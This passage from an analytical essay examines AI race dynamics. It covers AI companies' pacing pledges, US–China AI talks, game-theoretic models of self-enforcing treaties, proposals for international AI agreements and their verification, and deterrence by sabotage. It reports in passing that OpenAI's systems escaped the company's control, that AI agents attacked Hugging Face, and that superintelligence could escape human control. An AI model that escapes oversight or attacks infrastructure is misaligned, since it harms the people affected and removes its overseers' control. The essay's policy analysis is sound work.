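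The 14-day wait is weaker still. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If it took six generations of self-improving models to reach a critical level of ability, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic's researchers could also keep using the previous model during each wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and it could grow longer.

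The outside evaluators may matter more than either delay, because they could show rivals whether a company is keeping its commitments. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Zvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have less access than Amodei and Altman promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Altman and Brockman say it is hard to decide on precautions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Doubt about rivals' standards can be enough to keep a race going in an assurance game.

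Competition therefore does not make restraint impossible. Companies will sometimes accept a delay of weeks, but they have not committed to giving up their competitive position.

### What moved them

OpenAI slowed down after its own systems had escaped its control. A company in that position has selfish reasons for caution, since another escape could bring lawsuits, frighten customers and lead to new laws. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a danger that had not yet caused it any embarrassment.

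Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of concern for safety. Amodei says that no security incident prompted it, and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and better align it with its developers' aims. But Anthropic also gains from a reputation for care. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it gives careful companies a private reward that the simplest race models leave out. The reward depends on recruits and customers being able to tell which companies are more careful, and they can check a published rule more easily than the safety of an unreleased model.

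Anthropic's share sale makes the motive behind the essays harder to judge. Outlook India noted in September that the company was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive called for a slower industry, and the second essay appeared less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Some readers dismissed the first essay as marketing. But a plan to delay new products might also worry investors, so the timing alone does not show that the concern was insincere.

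Legal liability may affect how companies behave, though its effect is hard to see. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. It can't be enough for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and few people might survive to sue.

Future generations are largely absent from these explanations. Amodei's September essay warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Most people alive today would still be living when the danger and the benefit he describes arrived.

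Altman and Brockman come closer to an argument based on the long-term future. They would rather never create superintelligence than create it in a way that made humanity lose control of its own future. They also propose a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities, because even a perfectly aligned system could be out of control if people were far from understanding it. Such a limit could restrain AI long after the present race had ended. They say AI companies should not decide alone where to set it.

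Executives' silence about later generations fits the earlier finding that the interests of living people can justify a short delay. It doesn't reveal what executives privately care about, because they are speaking to living investors, customers and voters. Amodei doesn't support a longer delay. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great and because he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would help distinguish his fear of rivals from his desire for the benefits, which call for different remedies.

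### International bodies and their powers

Several international bodies now deal with AI, but none can make a developer stop.

| Body | What it does | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty experts assess research and report every year | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and others discuss policy and share experience | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Commits member states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI | Only through each member's own laws |
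| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten members cooperate on research, testing and guidance | None of its own |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments discuss risks and warn each other of serious incidents | None |

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to civilian uses of AI. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports could narrow the disagreements about risk that can start a race.

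The Council of Europe convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding treaty on the list. It does not cover national defence, it lets members exempt activities that protect national security, and it excludes most research on unreleased systems. An AI company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally might therefore fall outside the treaty.

All five bodies can inform governments, and some can help set standards, but governments did not design them to solve a prisoner's dilemma. None has inspectors who can enter a data centre, or penalties for a state that lets its companies race.

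### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a race, made their talks on AI more formal in 2026. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

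Describing the plan on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Shared tests could help both governments judge the danger in the same way, and an alert channel could stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither measure would prevent a government from racing if it wanted to.

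Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Chinese state media gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The military commitment covers how armed forces use AI, so it would not slow the development of more capable systems. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, without specifying them. That report deserves caution because Bessent described a narrower agreement and Chinese state media a looser one.

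Competition continued even in the week of the summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping such controls. A larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but each new control is also a sign to China that the United States means to stay ahead. Alberto reports that Beijing had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook".

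The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already see the new chip controls and Washington's shifting politics as tests of the relationship. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

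### Public opinion

Americans seem more willing than their government to accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found later that year that 64 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never developed.

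These answers are only indirect evidence of support for an international agreement. Neither question mentioned a treaty, asked people to accept inspections of American data centres, or asked what they would want if China refused to join. Neither survey asked people to give up a medical treatment they might need. A politician who proposed an agreement would probably start with public sympathy, but it is unclear how much would remain after an opponent warned that China was about to win.

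## What an international agreement on advanced AI would need in order to hold

No authority can force the United States or China to sign a treaty on AI, or to stay in one. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to comply and to stay. Economists worked out what this requires mainly by studying environmental treaties, and their results are discouraging for problems that many countries share.

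### How many countries join

The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses two models to show that self-enforcing environmental treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. A simpler model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) helps explain why.

In its simplest form, all countries are identical. A country that restrains itself pays a cost c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no country holds back on its own. If k countries form a treaty and decide together what to do, they count the benefit to every member, so they hold back only if

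kb ≥ c.

The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition. With 100 countries, b = 1 and c = 3.5, only four join, and each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other three, so they would stop restraining themselves too, and the country that left would get nothing. A fifth member would make the treaty unstable, because each of the five would get 1.5, but one that left would get 4 without restraining itself, since the other four would carry on.

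The four-member treaty achieves very little. Its members gain 0.5 each and the 96 outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 386. If all 100 countries held back, they would gain 9,650 in total.

Barrett finds that, depending on the problem, cooperation can fail among three countries or hold among 200. If c were 99.5 in the example, all 100 countries would join, because one country leaving would make restraint pointless for the rest. But each would gain only 0.5 from the treaty. He concludes that nearly all countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small.

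Countries deal with each other year after year, so they can also threaten to punish a member that breaks the treaty, but the others must be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose the punishment is that the others stop restraining themselves until the offender has held back alone for a while. During the time the offender holds back alone, each of the others gets a payoff of 1. In a four-member treaty, they would get only 0.5 each by forgiving the offender at once, so they prefer to punish. In a five-member treaty, they would get 1.5 each by forgiving, so they forgive, and a country that foresees this has no reason to fear the punishment.

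Some scholars think this theory puts too much weight on punishment. Chayes and Chayes argued that states keep the treaties they sign because international law requires it, and that sanctions seldom work. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply so readily because they avoid treaties that would require much of them. Barrett tested the first view by assuming that every country obeys any treaty it signs. In the simple model, this did not raise the number of members, because countries were still free not to sign. He added that a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, because leaving harms the other members most.

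That last point is less certain for AI. A state that cheats in secret could harm its rivals more than if it left openly, because it gains a head start while they hold back. If it left openly, they would know and could start racing too.

In this model, moderate concern for future people can make a good agreement more valuable without making it easier to reach. If every country counted later generations and b rose from 1 to 2, the stable treaty would shrink from four members to two. Outsiders would still get 4 each, though full cooperation would now give every country 196.5. The shortfall disappears only when b exceeds 3.5, because each country then holds back even without a treaty.

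### Payments, trade measures and minimum participation

Members can pay other countries to join. In the example, a fifth country that restrained itself would lose 2.5 after counting its own benefit, while the four members would gain 4 in total. They could pay it 2.5 and still be better off. But the treaty could now survive the loss of one member, so each of the original four would be tempted to leave and let the rest pay. Payments work better when the payers have another reason to stay, or when a few rich countries value restraint so highly that they would restrain themselves anyway.

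Trade can provide such a reason. Suppose trade between any two countries is worth 0.1 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. A country that joins gains trade with the members but loses it with everyone else. Once 63 countries belong, the trade it gains is worth more than the trade it gives up plus the 2.5 it loses through restraint, so every remaining country wants to join. With fewer members, the ban mainly cuts them off from the rest of the world, and they would do better to leave.

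A minimum-participation rule can get a treaty past this point. If the treaty takes effect only when 64 countries have ratified it, no country has to restrain itself or give up trade before enough others are ready to do the same. Membership can then grow to include every country. The threat of a trade ban is credible because a last outsider would lose trade worth 9.9, while each member would lose only 0.1 by enforcing the ban.

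The same rule does much less without trade measures. If a treaty required all 100 countries, a single refusal would deprive everyone of 96.5, which would give each country a strong reason to sign if it expected the others to keep to the rule. But the other 99 could still gain 95.5 each by going ahead without the country that refused, so they would probably drop the rule, and that country would benefit without contributing.

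Checking compliance also costs money, which affects how many countries join. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) note in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* that analysts usually use the idea of a self-enforcing agreement to predict how many countries will take part. If inspections cost each member 1 in the example, c rises to 4.5 and the stable treaty needs five members instead of four. Expensive checks can thus produce a larger treaty, although members gain less from it.

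### Why AI is easier in some ways and harder in others

Membership may be less of a problem for AI than for the climate, because few countries have the computing power to build the most advanced systems. If only four countries in the example had it, the four-member treaty would include every country it needed. Most other countries would give up very little by promising not to build these systems, since they lack the means to do so.

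AI chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms make most of the memory the chips need. A few governments could therefore keep most chips away from a country that refused to join, although China is building its own supply chain.

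However, the temptation to defect may be much stronger than with a climate treaty. A country that alone builds much more capable AI might gain power over the others, while one that stays out of a climate treaty only saves the cost of cutting emissions. That advantage could even grow as more rivals hold back.

A single country that broke the agreement could also cause a catastrophe despite everyone else's restraint. It would suffer too, but that deters only leaders who believe in the danger.

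The two leading countries also could not rely on their lead for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they think the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. A two-country agreement could therefore come first, but its members would soon need to bring in others.

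### The ozone treaty and the nuclear treaty

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because its largest parties needed little persuading. For the United States, the benefit of protecting its own people from ultraviolet radiation (b in the model) exceeded the cost of replacing the chemicals (c), even if other countries did nothing. The treaty also had a minimum-participation rule, under which it could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals.

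The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave smaller countries a reason to join, because members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which was similar in several respects but had no comparable way to deter free riders. He argues that skilled negotiators and respect for law cannot make up for unfavourable payoffs.

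Advanced AI lacks the ready substitutes that helped the ozone treaty succeed. Narrow AI systems for driving or medicine might provide many of the benefits people want, but they would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for military power.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel to AI in this respect, because it deals with a technology that gives power to whoever has it. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to hold disarmament talks.

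The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries without nuclear weapons and, according to Scher and colleagues, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Since 1997, many countries have also accepted a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. Governments give inspectors satellite images and other intelligence. Such intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea.

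People generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but it did not stop every country that badly wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea signed but later withdrew, then tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not end its programme. Outside powers have tried to restrain Iran's nuclear programme with sanctions, a negotiated limit in 2015, reported cyber-sabotage and air strikes in June 2025.

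The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked best on countries with a modest interest in the bomb, and it let the five countries with the most at stake keep their weapons. An AI agreement would have to start with the countries that gain most from racing. It would also have less room for failure. The world has so far survived four more countries getting nuclear weapons, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

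### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose forbidding superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, a halt that could last for decades. They expect superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes a broad treaty that countries would fill in later with separate protocols. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or AI systems.

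| | Halt on superintelligence | CIGI framework convention | Certification of jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some AI research | AI systems according to their risk, up to a complete ban | Civilian AI that does not meet minimum safety standards |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | A core group, then every state | Any state whose regulation passes an audit |
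| How others check compliance | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers | An agency monitors states and companies, by methods still to be developed | An international body audits national regulators |
| What happens to violators | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action | Measures that a council chooses, which could include sanctions | Other members restrict trade in AI products and chips |
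| What members gain | Confidence about rivals, and access to chips and permitted AI | A share of AI's benefits and of a joint laboratory's work | Access to members' markets and help with safe AI |

The draft halt measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what some near-leading models used in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. Members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, specialised AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility within 120 days.

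A council would run the agreement, initially with only two members, the United States and China, each holding a veto. A member that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. If the council unanimously agrees to call one, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the call. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence.

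Enforcement has a similar weakness. The draft permits members to destroy chips or data centres as a last resort, even in countries that never joined. This threat might deter a small state, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, because attacking either could provoke nuclear retaliation. The agreement between these two main members would depend mostly on whether each still feared superintelligence more than it wanted an advantage over the other. The threat of attack also carries dangers, which the next section considers.

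The CIGI proposal leaves the strictness of the limits to later decisions. Under its planned safety protocol, AI with negligible global risk would face no common rules, and developers of riskier systems would need a licence that met common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the next tier of risk, so companies would no longer race to build the most dangerous systems that countries still permit. Nobody could build a system with an unacceptable risk until someone found a way to make it safer.

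A political council would decide how much risk to accept, with advice from a scientific commission. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Nuclear regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below 1 in 10,000. Even that adds up to about 1 per cent over a century, and a global catastrophe would be far worse than damage to one reactor. When scientists disagree, the council would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. A government that considers the danger tiny would probably resist this.

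Unusually, the planned protocol names the interests and rights of future generations among its principles. This could help them when the council sets the tiers, though it gives nobody the power to speak for them. It is harder to explain why a leading country would hand its most advanced work to a joint laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge they have not settled how to persuade states to join, or how to verify and enforce the rules.

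Trager and colleagues give the fullest answer to the question of enforcement, using aviation as their model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it can't ground a plane. National authorities enforce its standards. If American regulators find that a country falls short, they can ban its airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules.

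The proposed AI organisation would likewise have no police force. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could lose its certificate if its rules were too lax or it failed to enforce them. Other members would then refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from that country, and could stop selling it specialised chips.

Trade bans create a free-rider problem of their own, because each government would like others to give up the trade while it continues. Trager and colleagues address this by having the organisation certify only countries that have written the bans into law. A government that quietly kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. They also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

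Certification would hurt a small exporter far more than it would hurt the United States. Few countries could do without American software or chips, so the threat of exclusion is weakest against the country with the most advanced companies. Almost every other country would have a strong reason to join if the American and Chinese markets were both inside the system, but if either stayed outside, its trading partners might prefer to stay outside too.

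The proposal also excludes military and intelligence projects. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, and they think arms control would take longer to negotiate. But a government that wanted to avoid the rules could place a dangerous project under military control. The system would therefore do more to raise standards among companies than to stop a race between two determined states.

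### How well others could verify the limits

Verification can deter violations without catching all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gained 5 by racing alone. If discovery brought a penalty of 20, a chance of discovery above one in four would deter it. But inspectors have to find a secret project before it finishes. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have about a 49 per cent chance of catching a three-year project in time, and only a 20 per cent chance of catching a one-year project.

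Large data centres are hard to hide because they occupy big buildings and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence agencies could probably find centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about groups of 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Enforcing their limit of 16 would therefore depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and police work inside each country. A government that wanted to hide a few hundred chips could obstruct all of these.

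Inspectors who have found the chips must still check how they are used, since the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Controls built into the chips might eventually let them do some of this remotely. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and said they had seen little progress since. Until such controls exist, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. Governments may resist, because inspectors may also learn a data centre's secrets.

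More efficient algorithms are the greatest threat to any limit of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows what would happen if this trend continued after an agreement began and chips did not improve.

| Years of further progress | Chips needed to match 10,000 at the start | Time for 16 H100s to match the largest run first allowed |
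|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3,333 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1,111 | 81 days |
| 3 | 370 | 27 days |
| 4 | 123 | 9 days |

After four years, a project that once needed a data centre visible to foreign intelligence could run on a group of chips that inspectors might never find. Soon afterwards, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a system as capable as one from the largest run the agreement first allowed. Members could keep lowering the limits, but the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers.

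Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at about 7.2 times, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as computing power, although they concede that bans on research are normally a bad idea.

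Research is harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and believe that a few hundred of them are critical. Inspectors could interview these people and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new approach might need only a handful of researchers with ordinary computers. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers asylum, because someone who fears superintelligence may report a secret project that satellites could not find. AI systems that do research themselves would weaken all of these checks, because they can't be interviewed and don't need to attend conferences.

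Limits on training would also come too late for systems that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and released many of them for anyone to copy. The draft limits further training of such models but lets people keep using them. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 already had enough training to do damage. If existing systems were dangerous, an agreement would have to control how people use chips day to day, which would be far more intrusive than limiting new training.

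On present evidence, verification could make a large secret training project risky for a state to attempt, at least for some years. Being confident that nobody anywhere was advancing AI would require controlling research, which no government has yet shown to be possible.

### Which agreement would survive a change of government

A treaty that protects later generations has to survive leaders who did not negotiate it. If each new American presidential term brought a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal, a treaty would have only a 7 per cent chance of lasting 25 terms, or a century. At 2 per cent per term, the chance would be about 60 per cent. These figures do not include the chance that China leaves.

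Giving a treaty unlimited duration does little to protect it. The United States and the Soviet Union set no end date for their 1987 treaty banning many land-based missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. A change of government more directly undermined the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although his predecessor had considered the agreement a success.

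The superintelligence draft has the strictest rules for leaving. A country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Neither the United States nor China could weaken the main limits without the other's consent. But a president who thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to honour the exit rules, and the remaining members might not dare to enforce them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. A country that withdrew could then lose its chips, but a government might refuse to give a rival that power.

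The CIGI convention would probably be easier to keep in force, since a government could accept its general aims without accepting every protocol. But this also means the convention could last for a century without its members ever adopting its ban on the most dangerous systems. The joint laboratory might give countries a stronger reason to stay if it supplied medicines or other benefits that they would lose by leaving.

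Certification has the best chance of lasting. Its rules would be part of each country's laws, so a new leader would often need the legislature to repeal them. Companies would have invested in meeting the standards, and exporters would want to keep their foreign customers. Most importantly, a government that believed AI was safe would still lose trade by leaving. The halt on superintelligence would give such a government far less reason to stay.

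Yet certification would last because it requires less. It might hold companies to decent safety standards for decades without preventing a military race, which may be the greatest danger to future people. Governments could combine the two approaches by starting with certification and chip controls, then adding limits on training as verification improves. Scher and colleagues also favour starting with milder steps, such as sharing information and announcing large training runs in advance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 is a small step of this sort.

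How long an agreement must last depends on how quickly people can make advanced AI safe and whether new dangers keep appearing. The superintelligence draft would lift its restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and governments could prevent misuse. If this took 30 years and little danger remained, the agreement would have to survive seven or eight American presidential terms. It would have to last indefinitely if each new generation of AI brought new dangers.

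Control over chips may not hold an agreement together for long. It gives members power over outsiders only while a few companies make the most advanced chips and AI developers need thousands of them. China's chip industry could learn to make such chips, and better algorithms could let developers use far fewer. By then, members would need other reasons to stay, such as valuable trade with each other or a shared belief that the danger is real.

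## Whether a global institution is necessary, and what dangers it brings

Even if states fail to cooperate on AI, solving the problem may not require a global institution. Two governments might reach an agreement, or each country might control its own companies. Such arrangements look weakest if a dangerous technology could spread so widely that a single failure in any country would be enough for disaster.

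### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

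Bostrom's main example is an imagined atomic bomb that anyone could make from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If the easy bomb were possible, a government could ban nuclear physics, but some students would work out the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but voters might accept that only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that atomic bombs turned out to be hard to make.

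Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on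 governance.

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Secrets leak, and other people rediscover them. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Even halving the number of people with destructive motives would, he suggests, lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would require. If the number could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely, halving the number of dangerous people covers only 0.3 of a step, or 5 per cent of the range.

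That leaves two general remedies, and some dangers require both. The first is for states to police their citizens well enough to stop almost any individual. Bostrom illustrates this with a tag that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day. The second is global governance strong enough to compel states that refuse to police their citizens or that want to use the technology themselves.

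Preventing catastrophic AI everywhere is hard even if each country is very likely to succeed. Suppose people in fifty countries could build a catastrophic AI system, and each country has a 99 per cent chance of stopping them in any year. Over ten years, the chance that somebody succeeds is above 99 per cent. It falls to about 5 per cent if each country's yearly chance of stopping them rises to 99.99 per cent. If people in only two countries could build the system, a 99 per cent chance in each would keep the ten-year risk to 18 per cent.

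For now, advanced AI is much closer to the two-country case, because the largest training runs need data centres that few countries have. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of conflict between states, each with an incentive to use a technology that all would prefer nobody used. AI would resemble the home-made bomb only if better algorithms let small groups build superintelligence on ordinary computers. But Bostrom warns against waiting until the danger is obvious. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, and the time between a clear warning and a disaster could be days.

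The argument has two gaps as a case for a global AI institution. The policing he describes is aimed mainly at acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city, whereas a great many people want more capable AI. He also says that one superpower could in theory meet the need, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. If the hypothesis is true, then, someone must be able to prevent catastrophe everywhere, but it need not be a global institution.

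### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between the two leading countries would address the most dangerous race with the fewest negotiators. Each government would need to trust only one other, and each already has intelligence agencies that watch its rival. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. But they also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of a system's abilities are often wrong, so each side might still misjudge how far ahead the other is.

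But other competitors would soon catch up, and the United States and China could respond by denying chips to everyone else. They would then govern AI for the whole world without consulting other countries, which is one of the things people fear from a global institution. Inviting other states to join on agreed terms would be fairer, but it would also make the agreement more like a global body.

### National law and liability

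Governments already have courts, police and power over the companies on their territory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should put most of its effort into domestic governance, because international institutions are weakening and every country will regard control over AI as a matter of sovereignty. Brief opportunities for international cooperation may arise, but according to the paper, the United States is likely to take them only if it already has rules that work at home. The paper argues for private governance organisations, partly because they can operate across borders more easily than governments.

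National law can end a race among companies in the same country by forbidding all of them to cut corners, so that none gains by doing it first. It can also make companies pay for ordinary harm, but liability is a much weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $10 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. Fines for dangerous conduct that hurts nobody would narrow the gap, because a company can pay those.

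National laws alone would not end the race between states, because they don't bind foreign rivals. Later generations would also depend on what legislators were willing to do for them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that could give its owner total dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side threatened nuclear retaliation if attacked. Sabotage, however, would stop a project before it succeeded.

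In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such threats are credible because AI development is easy to disrupt. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of equipment in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with poor security. They propose a fairly specific red line, the point at which AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own. A state would respond to a worrying project with mild interference at first, then with more severe attacks.

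Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The two-state game, in which a state that raced alone gained 5 on balance, illustrates their objection. Suppose the rival has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project in time. If the state loses nothing extra when it is stopped, racing is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, against 0 for holding back, so it still races. If it also loses an investment worth 10, racing is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4, so it holds back. Deterrence therefore depends on how much a state loses if its project is stopped, as well as on how likely that is.

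Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a determined rival, because it delays the project and forces the rival to spend heavily on protection. That is right, but it requires actually carrying out attacks, possibly against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues consider a preventive attack doubtful in present conditions, but add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might be again if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

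Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see further problems with deterrence. It works only if the leaders on both sides already believe in it, and some may not. Better hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary. States might also train AI systems to favour their own side and police their rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that an unrestrained race also risks war, and that deterrence could leave more time for safety research.

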